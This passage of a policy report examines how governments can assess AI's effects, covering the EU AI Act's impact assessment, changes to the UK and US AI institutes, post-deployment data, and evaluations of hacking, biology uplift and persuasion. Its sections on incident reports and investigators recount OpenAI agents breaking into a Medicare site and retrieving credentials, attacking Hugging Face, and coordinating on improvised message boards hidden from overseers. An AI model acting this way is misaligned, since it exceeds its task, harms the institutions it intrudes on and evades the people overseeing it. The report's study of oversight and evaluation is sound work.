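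Some effects also cross from one sector to another. The survey predicts that AI will take over parts of journalism and programming, and that the people who lose this work will compete for jobs that need social skills or dexterity, many of them already badly paid. A study of publishing would count the lost jobs, and a study of care homes might find that recruitment had become easier, but only someone who looked at both would connect a fall in carers' wages with AI. This is a forecast, but it shows why good sector studies can miss a large effect.

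Governments therefore need separate studies of models, products, sectors and society, and some way to connect them. A simple way would be to keep a register of which models run inside which products. Without it, officials who learn of a flaw in a model cannot find the hospitals that depend on that model.

### From capability to impact

Even a study of a single harm has to cover several steps. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI capability to the damage it causes into five. A developer creates a capability (development), people gain access to it (diffusion), and somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm (use). That use then causes harm (initial harm), and further damage follows (impact). In the paper's example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms company's staff. The initial harm occurs when he gets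 into the company's files, and the impact occurs when a hostile state buys the files and copies a weapon.

A government would have to find out a great deal to assess the impact of AI uses such as voice-cloning fraud, in which a criminal phones a parent in her child's voice and asks for money.

| Step | What happens | What a government would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can copy a voice | How long a recording it needs, how often listeners believe the copy, what each copy costs |
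| Diffusion | The tool goes on sale, and free versions appear | Who can get it, and how easily users can remove its safeguards |
| Use | Criminals phone parents with cloned voices | How many such calls they make, and how many merely replace older scams |
| Initial harm | Some parents send money | What share of calls succeed, and who falls for them |
| Impact | Families lose savings, and banks become more cautious | Losses after refunds, who bears them, what the precautions cost |

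An official who has information about only one step can easily draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose that, before voice cloning, criminals made 100,000 scam calls a month, one in 200 succeeded and the average victim lost £2,000. That is 500 victims and £1 million a month. Cloning then makes calls so cheap that criminals make a million a month. People grow wary and only one call in 500 succeeds, but there are now 2,000 victims a month, who lose £4 million. An official who tracked only the success rate would see it fall by 60 percent and might conclude that the threat was shrinking.

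The extra £3 million counts as AI's effect only if the old scams would have continued at the old rate. This baseline problem arises mainly at the use step. The UK's AI Safety Institute designed its "human uplift" tests with this problem in mind. They compare what people can do with a model to what they can do with existing tools, such as internet search. Such a test could show whether a cloned voice fools more parents than a skilled human impersonator does, but not how many criminals will use voice cloning.

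Bernardi and colleagues use the five steps to sort policies as well as harms. Besides controlling the model itself, a government can make misuse harder or more expensive (avoidance), make it less likely to succeed (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). Against voice fraud, phone companies could block callers who disguise their numbers, and banks could delay unusual transfers. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims who are tricked into making a bank transfer. In the example, full refunds would leave the total loss at £4 million but move it from families to the firms. A delay that stopped half the transfers would cut the loss to £2 million, but honest customers would have to wait too. The same capability can therefore do very different amounts of damage in two countries, even though a test of the model would give the same result in both.

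Information about access goes out of date fastest. One estimate put the computing cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to figures that Bernardi and colleagues cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. This is the same trend that worries Barnett. Bernardi and colleagues conclude from it that societies should put more effort into the later steps. A government that followed this advice would need to know much more about banks, phone networks and victims than about models.

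Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that any real case has a huge number of causal steps, which analysts could divide up in several equally valid ways. The scheme also suits crimes better than gradual change. A fraud succeeds at a particular moment, but no single event marks when translators' pay began to fall, so an analyst would have to choose one more or less arbitrarily.

### Benefits, and who receives them

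A government's assessment has to cover the benefits of advanced AI, which Bernardi and colleagues deliberately leave out. Voice cloning, for example, can be used for fraud, but it also gives a voice back to people who have lost their own to motor neurone disease. An assessment that covered only the fraud would make a ban seem to have no drawbacks.

Benefits depend on a similar series of steps. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* cites a Google Health model that outperformed radiologists at predicting the risk of breast cancer from mammograms. The model will reduce deaths only if hospitals buy it, radiologists act on its warnings and surgeons have time to treat the extra patients. Counting its test score as the benefit would be the same mistake as counting a convincing fake voice as the harm.

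Totals can also hide who gains and who loses. If AI raises the incomes of a million people by £1,000 each and cuts those of 50,000 others by £20,000 each, average income does not change. According to the survey, the gains will probably be very uneven unless institutions change a great deal. Poorer people are less able to pay for personalised medicine, and rich countries can invest in AI sooner. A single accuracy figure for face analysis would have concealed the uneven performance that *Gender Shades* found. An assessment therefore has to record results for separate groups from the start, because analysts usually cannot reconstruct them from an average.

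### How the European Commission assessed the AI Act

The European Commission faced these choices of scope when it prepared the AI Act. It began work in 2018 with a group of 52 experts. More than 350 organisations tried out a checklist developed from the group's guidelines, and more than 1,250 stakeholders commented on a policy paper. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, with an analysis of about 90 pages.

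The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) describes risks to safety and fundamental rights, and the difficulty of enforcing existing law against opaque systems. The Commission also worried that companies would hesitate to adopt a technology that people distrusted, and that member states would each pass different laws. It compared five options:

- a voluntary label for AI systems
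- separate rules for particular sectors
- mandatory requirements for high-risk applications
- the same requirements, plus voluntary codes of conduct for all other applications
- mandatory requirements for every application

The Commission chose mandatory requirements for high-risk applications and voluntary codes for the rest. Industry and public authorities agreed with limiting the requirements to high-risk uses, while citizens and civil society groups were more likely to object.

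The Commission estimated that compliance would cost between €100 million and €500 million in total by 2025, or up to 4 to 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI. Verification could add another 2 to 5 percent. It expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to count as high-risk, with no compulsory costs for the rest. It also expected each member state to need between one and 25 full-time supervisors.

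Critics and defenders soon disputed these numbers. The supporting study, written by consultants, had estimated compliance at 17 percent of AI investment costs, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. Haataja and Bryson (2021) explain in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that part of the difference arose because the Commission, which used the study as its main source, left out some categories of cost. The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that published Castro's warning about pauses, claimed that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS (2021), a Brussels research institute that had worked on the study, replied that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The think tank's figure probably came from adding one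 year's maintenance to the top of that range, which gives about €401,000. Only a company without a quality management system would pay that much.

The Commission described benefits such as greater trust and legal certainty but did not quantify them, so readers had no figure to compare with the costs, whether those were 5 or 17 percent. No one can check the cost estimate against actual costs in the period it covered either, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply in 2025.

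A larger problem was that the Commission sorted AI by application, which does not suit general-purpose models well. The mandatory options differed mainly in which applications they covered. But a school's exam marker and a shop's chatbot can run on the same model. Under the 2021 proposal, the exam marker would count as high-risk and its provider would have to document how it worked. The developer of the underlying model would have no duties of its own, although it might be the only one that knew what data the model was trained on.

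The European Commission's full *Impact Assessment* (2021) calls AI "an emerging general-purpose technology", but this refers to AI as a whole family of techniques. The staff also noted that most AI systems were still rule-based, meaning they followed instructions written by programmers.

EU governments began to discuss rules for general-purpose AI in late 2021. In December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, the Council adopted a position that extended some of the requirements for high-risk AI to general-purpose systems. It left the details to a later Commission act, which was to follow a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. The Parliament voted in June 2023 for direct duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the two institutions reached a deal that December. The final AI Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to a later Commission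 proposal to amend it. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Legislators wrote these duties into the Act without waiting for the impact assessment the Council had planned.

### Could the Commission have done better?

The Commission has a reasonable defence, since hardly anyone in 2021 expected a chatbot to reach 100 million people within about two months, as ChatGPT reportedly did. The British government made a similar judgment, and it was not simply copying the Commission, because ministers wanted British rules to differ from European ones. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how successive British governments told existing regulators to govern AI where people used it. A policy paper of July 2022 still recommended regulating the use of AI rather than the technology. ChatGPT raised doubts about this approach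 in London too, but Britain responded with an institute and a summit and did not regulate the development of advanced models. The agreement between the two governments makes the Commission's judgment look more reasonable, but both may have overlooked the same thing.

OpenAI had already been offering GPT-3 to selected customers since June 2020, ten months before the Commission's proposal, and this one model could translate, summarise and write simple code. The Commission's staff wrote about 15 pages on the problems AI was causing and less than one on how those problems would evolve. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first draft in December 2020 and gave a positive second opinion, but the proposal still had no rules for general-purpose models.

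Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, attributes the weakness to the method. A regulator who sorts technologies by risk has to estimate how likely a bad outcome is and how bad it would be, and Fry argues that for some AI nobody can calculate either. This criticism fits general-purpose models well, because officials cannot rank a model's uses by risk before anyone knows what the uses are. But risk categories work tolerably for systems with one known purpose, such as exam marking, so the criticism does not show that the Commission should have abandoned them for those systems.

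The drafters could not have predicted ChatGPT, but their method should have allowed for something like it. The proposal let the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list, but only within areas the list already covered, and the Commission planned to evaluate the law five years after it became applicable. The drafters had prepared for new uses of AI but not for a new kind of product. They would have found this gap with little effort by considering one rough scenario in which thousands of applications shared a single model. A duty to revisit the scope before the final vote would also have helped, since more than three years passed between the proposal and the law.

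### A remit that officials can fulfil

A government that wants to avoid the Commission's omission may try to assess everything, and Britain came close to this when it founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for the institute to test: capabilities that help people do harm, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and the risk that humans lose control of AI. The work on society alone covered psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination, and trust in democratic institutions. The government expected the list to grow, but conceded that many of these effects were "diffuse and hard-to-measure".

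A remit this broad creates two practical problems. Specialists in biological weapons and specialists in discrimination use different methods, so a small institute would have only a few people working on each subject and might not finish assessing any of them. Nobody could say the institute had failed at its job, either, because it could always point to other work it was doing.

On 14 February 2025, the UK government narrowed the range of risks its AI Safety Institute was to assess. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and directed it towards weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that its work would not change. He told the UK Parliament in a written statement that the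 work did not centre on bias or freedom of speech, and that his department dealt with them. That may be true of the institute's daily work, but in 2023 the government had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the institute's priorities. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

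The American institute made a similar change four months later. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre, which is housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has since become CAISSI, but the task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost the same, with "SI" in place of "AI".

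The centre kept producing results under its narrower remit. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That count does not measure their quality. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can no longer judge new work.

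However, a centre that waits for risks to be "demonstrable" will favour those that are easy to test over those that are large. A laboratory can demonstrate within days that a model finds a flaw in a piece of software, but it cannot demonstrate that AI is lowering wages or weakening trust in elections. The American remit makes one exception by requiring the centre to assess how widely people adopt foreign AI systems, which no test of a model can measure.

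Narrowing an institute's remit does little damage if another body takes over the work it drops. In the United States, part of this work has gone to a separate NIST consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. It has task groups on "risks and impacts" and on the bias and limitations of generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium was founded in 2024, and NIST published no records of its meetings or accomplishments over the next two years.

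A government can also narrow an assessment by starting from a consequence. Bernardi and colleagues advise analysts to choose one use, harm or impact and work out the other steps from it. The British institute could do this with fraud, which is still in its remit. Its new criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales. Together they could test how well models clone voices, ask the police how often criminals use cloned voices, and compare the losses with what banks refund.

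## How a government gets the information

Officials tracing fraud from a cloned voice to a victim's bank account would need information from largely unrelated organisations. The company that sells the cloning tool knows who its customers are, phone companies know how many calls were made, and banks know how much victims lost. A government institute can test the voice model itself but depends on others for the rest. An agency writing a regulatory impact assessment can make do with existing studies, but there are few studies of a technology that changes every few months, and private companies hold most of the data.

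### Who holds what

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) maps these data and argues that governments should monitor AI systems after release. It first describes the companies between a model and its users. A developer trains the model. A host runs it on large computers and answers requests over the internet. Microsoft, for instance, hosts a model from the French developer Mistral. An application developer builds the product people see, as Duolingo did with a language tutor that runs on GPT-4. OpenAI fills all three roles for ChatGPT.

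Stein and colleagues sort the data that arise after release into three kinds:

| Kind of data | Examples | Who usually has it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and use of models | Number of requests by industry and region, minutes of downtime | Hosts | Coarse, and commercially sensitive |
| Use of applications | Purpose of requests, how often a system uses a web browser or other tools, chat logs from consenting users | Application developers | Privacy, and users who agree to share may be unusual |
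| Incidents and impacts | Closed accounts, accidents and near misses, effects on jobs | Companies, victims, regulators and researchers, each in part | No agreed definition of an incident |

Most of the value of these sources comes from linking them. Suppose hosts' figures show that 300 employers use one model, application developers report that 200 of them use it to screen CVs, and applicants with foreign names have complained about 40 of the 200. Each complaint looks like one employer's lapse until the linked records show that the same model screened all the CVs. Before blaming the model, officials would still have to compare these employers with similar ones that screen CVs by hand.

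Even the companies lack some of this information. According to *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), they mostly have the records they generate by running a service, but not the findings that would require separate research.

### Public products and early access

Anyone can buy a subscription to a chatbot and test it, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to rely on this kind of access. Researchers with no special access have gathered a million ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to share them, estimated traffic from web statistics and compiled databases of AI incidents from news reports. Others can check this work by repeating it. But people who know they are sharing a conversation may leave out the embarrassing or criminal ones, and journalists miss harms that nobody noticed. Stein and Dunlop noted in 2024 that companies disclosed less about how their models were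 used after release than about how they had built them.

The British and American institutes have voluntary agreements with leading developers to test models before public release, so officials can see the results first-hand. These agreements depend on the companies' goodwill, and the companies that share the most are not necessarily the ones whose information officials most need. In June 2026 President Trump invited developers to submit models for government evaluation before wide release. By mid-September the White House had not explained how officials would judge safety, according to *Конгресс начал расследование против OpenAI после взлома Hugging Face роем ИИ-моделей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

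Testing before release also misses models that a company never means to release. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI did not intend to release the Medicare model or the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so testing every product before launch would not have covered either one.

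### Compulsory reports

A government can also order companies to report. In Britain, the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the Office for National Statistics (ONS) require businesses to answer its surveys. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission. Stein and colleagues also cite the Act's Articles 72 and 73, under which providers of high-risk systems must collect performance data and report serious incidents. But in 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

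Officials can check one company's report against another's. If an application developer reports a million requests a month and its host bills it for ten million, one of them has made a mistake or lied.

But officials have to know enough to ask the right questions, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that its agents had been using improvised message boards to communicate during training since May, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A regulator who wrote a questionnaire that spring would hardly have thought to ask about message boards.

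### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

Incident reports have less of this problem, because the company tells officials about something they did not know to ask about. The report may come late, though, as it did with Medicare. OpenAI had asked its model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), the model found a way into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

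Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to the Australian parliament, to reconstruct what followed the breach. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) gives the date of the public announcement.

| Stage | Australian dates, 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
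| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Until the Prime Minister's office heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| Until the government told the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

A law that gave companies 72 hours to report a breach would have brought the email forward to 15 August and cut the 97 days by 26. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because no deadline can start until a company knows what happened. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack, and the Australian government's own systems had missed it. Those 54 days would have been shorter only if OpenAI had watched its agents more closely or Services Australia had noticed the intruder.

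The government was slow as well. OpenAI wrote to an address for security tips from the public, and staff saw the message about 36 hours later in a daily check. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but the news took another four days to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

The email was also partly wrong. OpenAI's security team wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays most of that statement, reports that the model had retrieved credentials.

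Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Early reports are more likely to contain errors like the one about credentials, so a reporting law would also need to require corrections.

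OpenAI's review found activity on three other Australian government sites, which shows how hard it is to define an incident. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the statistics they downloaded appear to have been public. At the Victorian health department, they used an exposed access key to obtain survey statistics, and OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this data they should have been able to see. A duty to report only successful break-ins would not cover the institute's case and perhaps not Victoria's.

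Experience with older reporting systems suggests that reports do little good where nobody has the money or authority to act on them. Stein and colleagues cite research showing that hospital incident reporting works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. Accident investigation boards have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries.

### What investigators saw at OpenAI

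After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators saw far more than any routine report would contain, but they depended on OpenAI to show it to them. OpenAI let in two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits in July and August 2026.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts showing what individual agents did and how they reasoned, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set, for a total of about 1,300. The investigators also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent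 action behind each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board.

The investigators could not use the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted, and they could request data but not take it directly from the company's systems. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the agents' earlier message boards and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The inquiry also did not cover the effectiveness of the company's safeguards or its plans to fix the problem. The Decoder reports that METR had called for full investigations to cover safeguards and trace misbehaviour to specific training runs, which could take weeks or months.

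OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report except the broad terms of the arrangement. In return, METR could state whether anything important was missing, and it wrote that nothing was, except where noted. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It admitted that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. Any investigator who depends on being invited back will feel some of that pressure.

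Officials can seek information from AI companies that the companies have not offered. Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). A senator's letter does not by itself compel an answer, but a subpoena does, and California's attorney general served one on OpenAI at the end of September. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

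### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell investigators which documents to demand. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Department of Justice also asks anyone with information about such incidents to come forward.

A public warning is less useful to officials than a document. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, was acting responsibly, iXBT reported. Officials learned from his statement that an insider was alarmed, but they got little they could verify. If an employee describes a particular test result, officials can demand the original from the company and compare the two. Few people will risk their careers to disclose such details without legal protection, which California has given some employees of large AI developers since January 2026.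 Even a protected whistleblower sees only part of the company and may misunderstand it.

### Usage data

Hosts and application developers already keep records that would be useful for an assessment. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask for a few figures first, such as the number of requests by industry, and use them to decide what to ask for next. The ONS already receives anonymised data from payment companies and publishes them for economic research. Similar data from AI hosts might show earlier than a business survey would that hospitals had come to depend on one model.

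Other figures are harder to interpret. If a developer closes 1,000 accounts for misuse one month and 500 the next, misuse may have halved or the company may have searched less thoroughly. A company that must report the number has a reason to search less thoroughly. Officials could test how well the company detects misuse by sending abusive requests themselves and counting how many it catches.

Some use never appears in a host's records, because many developers let anyone download their models and a user can run a small one on a private computer. Barnett notes that most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so most use is probably visible for now. A government could learn a lot from a few cloud companies, but it would learn less if the chips spread more widely.

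Stein and colleagues also compare AI with medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration combines data on whole populations with doctors' observations of individual patients, and can add warnings to a drug or have it taken off the market. Patients' records usually show which drug they took and why, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that an AI system read their CV. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to encourage watermarks on AI output and identifiers that show which developer is accountable for an AI agent.

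### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies fear that data on who uses AI, and where, would show competitors which markets to enter. Stein and colleagues take this concern seriously but think that publishing a limited amount could encourage useful competition. They also warn that promising companies full confidentiality can create conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. One possible compromise, based on METR's arrangement, is for investigators to see the raw material, publish less than they see, and state whether anything important is missing. This would work better if a judge or independent official had the final say on redactions.

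The case for privacy is strongest for chat logs, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and politics. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of conversations limits political freedom, and mention proposals to monitor only businesses that use autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. Companies already scan chats automatically for misuse, and Stein and colleagues want any wider analysis to work the same way, with as few people as possible able to see personal data. Researchers can also run their analysis on the company's computers and receive only totals for groups large enough that no one can be identified. Totals are enough to answer most questions in an impact assessment.

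Incident reports can also teach criminals how to repeat an attack, so Stein and colleagues want governments to control how agencies share them. A central store of companies' secrets would attract thieves, and the Medicare breach gives companies reason to doubt that a government could protect it. Officials can reduce this risk by inspecting the most sensitive material on the company's premises, as METR did. They need a legal right of entry to do this, which some bills would give them.

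## Testing what AI systems can do

Once officials have access to a model, they can give it tasks they choose and record the results. Regulatory impact assessment, which can rely on existing studies, has no equivalent to this testing.

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, rather than its effects in the world. In the simplest evaluations, testers give a model a task and count how often it succeeds. Uplift studies, such as the British institute's, compare people with and without AI help. Other experiments measure how interacting with a model changes what people think or do.

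### A simulated attack on a company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each exercise tests one skill, and a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines.

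AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. The evaluators gave each model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it work on its own with up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

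In May 2026 AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, a gap at least this large in the newer version's favour would appear by chance almost one time in five even if the two versions were equally good. Results on AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems, are better evidence of improvement. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished the attack on this network in three of ten attempts, and that no model had finished it before. Anyone relying on the April result would have underestimated the newer version, which had the same name.

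The results also depend on how much computing the evaluators use. Mythos Preview kept getting further as its token budget grew, and AISI expects it would have continued to improve beyond 100 million tokens. A failure therefore shows only that the model did not succeed with that token budget and those tools and instructions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities of advanced AI in general as dependent on prompting, the tools connected to a model and the systems around it.

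A success supports a firmer conclusion, but only about conditions like those of the test. From the April result, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it network access. It drew no conclusion about well-defended systems, because the simulation had no security staff on watch, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also cautioned that the first version's failure on Cooling Tower revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the office part of that network.

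### Novices in a laboratory

One of the most serious fears about advanced AI is that a chatbot could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. In 2025, leading models outscored experts on some written biology tests, but those tests do not involve hands-on lab work such as keeping cells alive. A model that answers expert questions well may also be of little help to someone who does not know what to ask.

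*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment on this question. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

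For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in research. Staff taught them safety but nothing about the science, and the people who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them. The internet group provides the baseline, which a regulatory analyst usually has to estimate. Because access to AI was assigned at random, any systematic difference between the groups should be due to AI.

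The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) achieved. This difference is not evidence that AI hindered anyone, since one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. The finer measures mostly favoured the AI group. In growing human cells, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

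Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly lowering the chance of success or more than doubling it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

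The experiment was too small and had too few successes for its main result to rule out a benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from roughly 7 percent to 12 percent, the experiment would have detected the difference only 36 percent of the time. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the experiment would have missed the effect about one time in four.

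The participants also used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Participants struggled most with a task that required analysing genetic sequences, where the models often gave wrong answers. Hong and colleagues point to newer, specialised biology tools that make far fewer such errors, and expect novices to get better at using AI. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A new trial with current models would give a better answer, but it would take months, and the models would change in the meantime.

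Even a large effect in such a trial would not show that an amateur could make a virus at home, because the participants were given a working laboratory and materials and did not have to combine the steps into one project. The trial supports only the conclusion that models of mid-2025 did not quickly turn novices into competent virologists and probably gave them modest help.

### A contest of persuasion

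The laboratory trial measured the success of the people using the AI, but persuasion works on somebody else. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 paid online volunteers. Several of the researchers work at AISI, which funded the study, so it is an example of a government directly investigating AI's effects on people.

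In the first three experiments, each volunteer rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned the volunteer to a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, without revealing which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Afterwards, everyone rated the position again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

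The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

Compared with the control group, AI moved people by about 13 points, while elite debaters moved them by 8.3, canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7. The debaters then had eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their average rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

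The AI lost its persuasive advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed. It normally answered within a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

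The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting volunteers give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI or a canvasser. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

This design comes closer to measuring an impact than the other two, because random assignment shows that the conversations caused the change. But the change mostly faded. In September 2026, after a median of ten months, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the volunteers from the first three experiments again. AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half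 months. The results also come from text conversations between strangers, so they may not apply to a speech, a doorstep visit or advice from a friend.

### From a capability to an impact

A persuasive model influences an election only if voters talk to it. If a campaign held conversations like those in the experiment with 2 percent of voters and moved each by 13 points, the average across the electorate would shift by about a quarter of a point. At the rate the researchers found the effect fades, less than a twentieth of a point would remain after ten months. Canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, but a campaign that used them to reach 20 percent of voters would start with an average shift of 1.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about reach and add that many people will not spend 14 minutes on such a conversation unless they are paid. They have not yet tested whether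 repeated conversations could make the effect last longer.

The effect of a campaign's chatbot also depends on what it replaces. If it replaced leaflets that were more misleading, part of its effect could be beneficial. Measuring this requires data on what people read and whom they talk to, which experiments on a model cannot supply.

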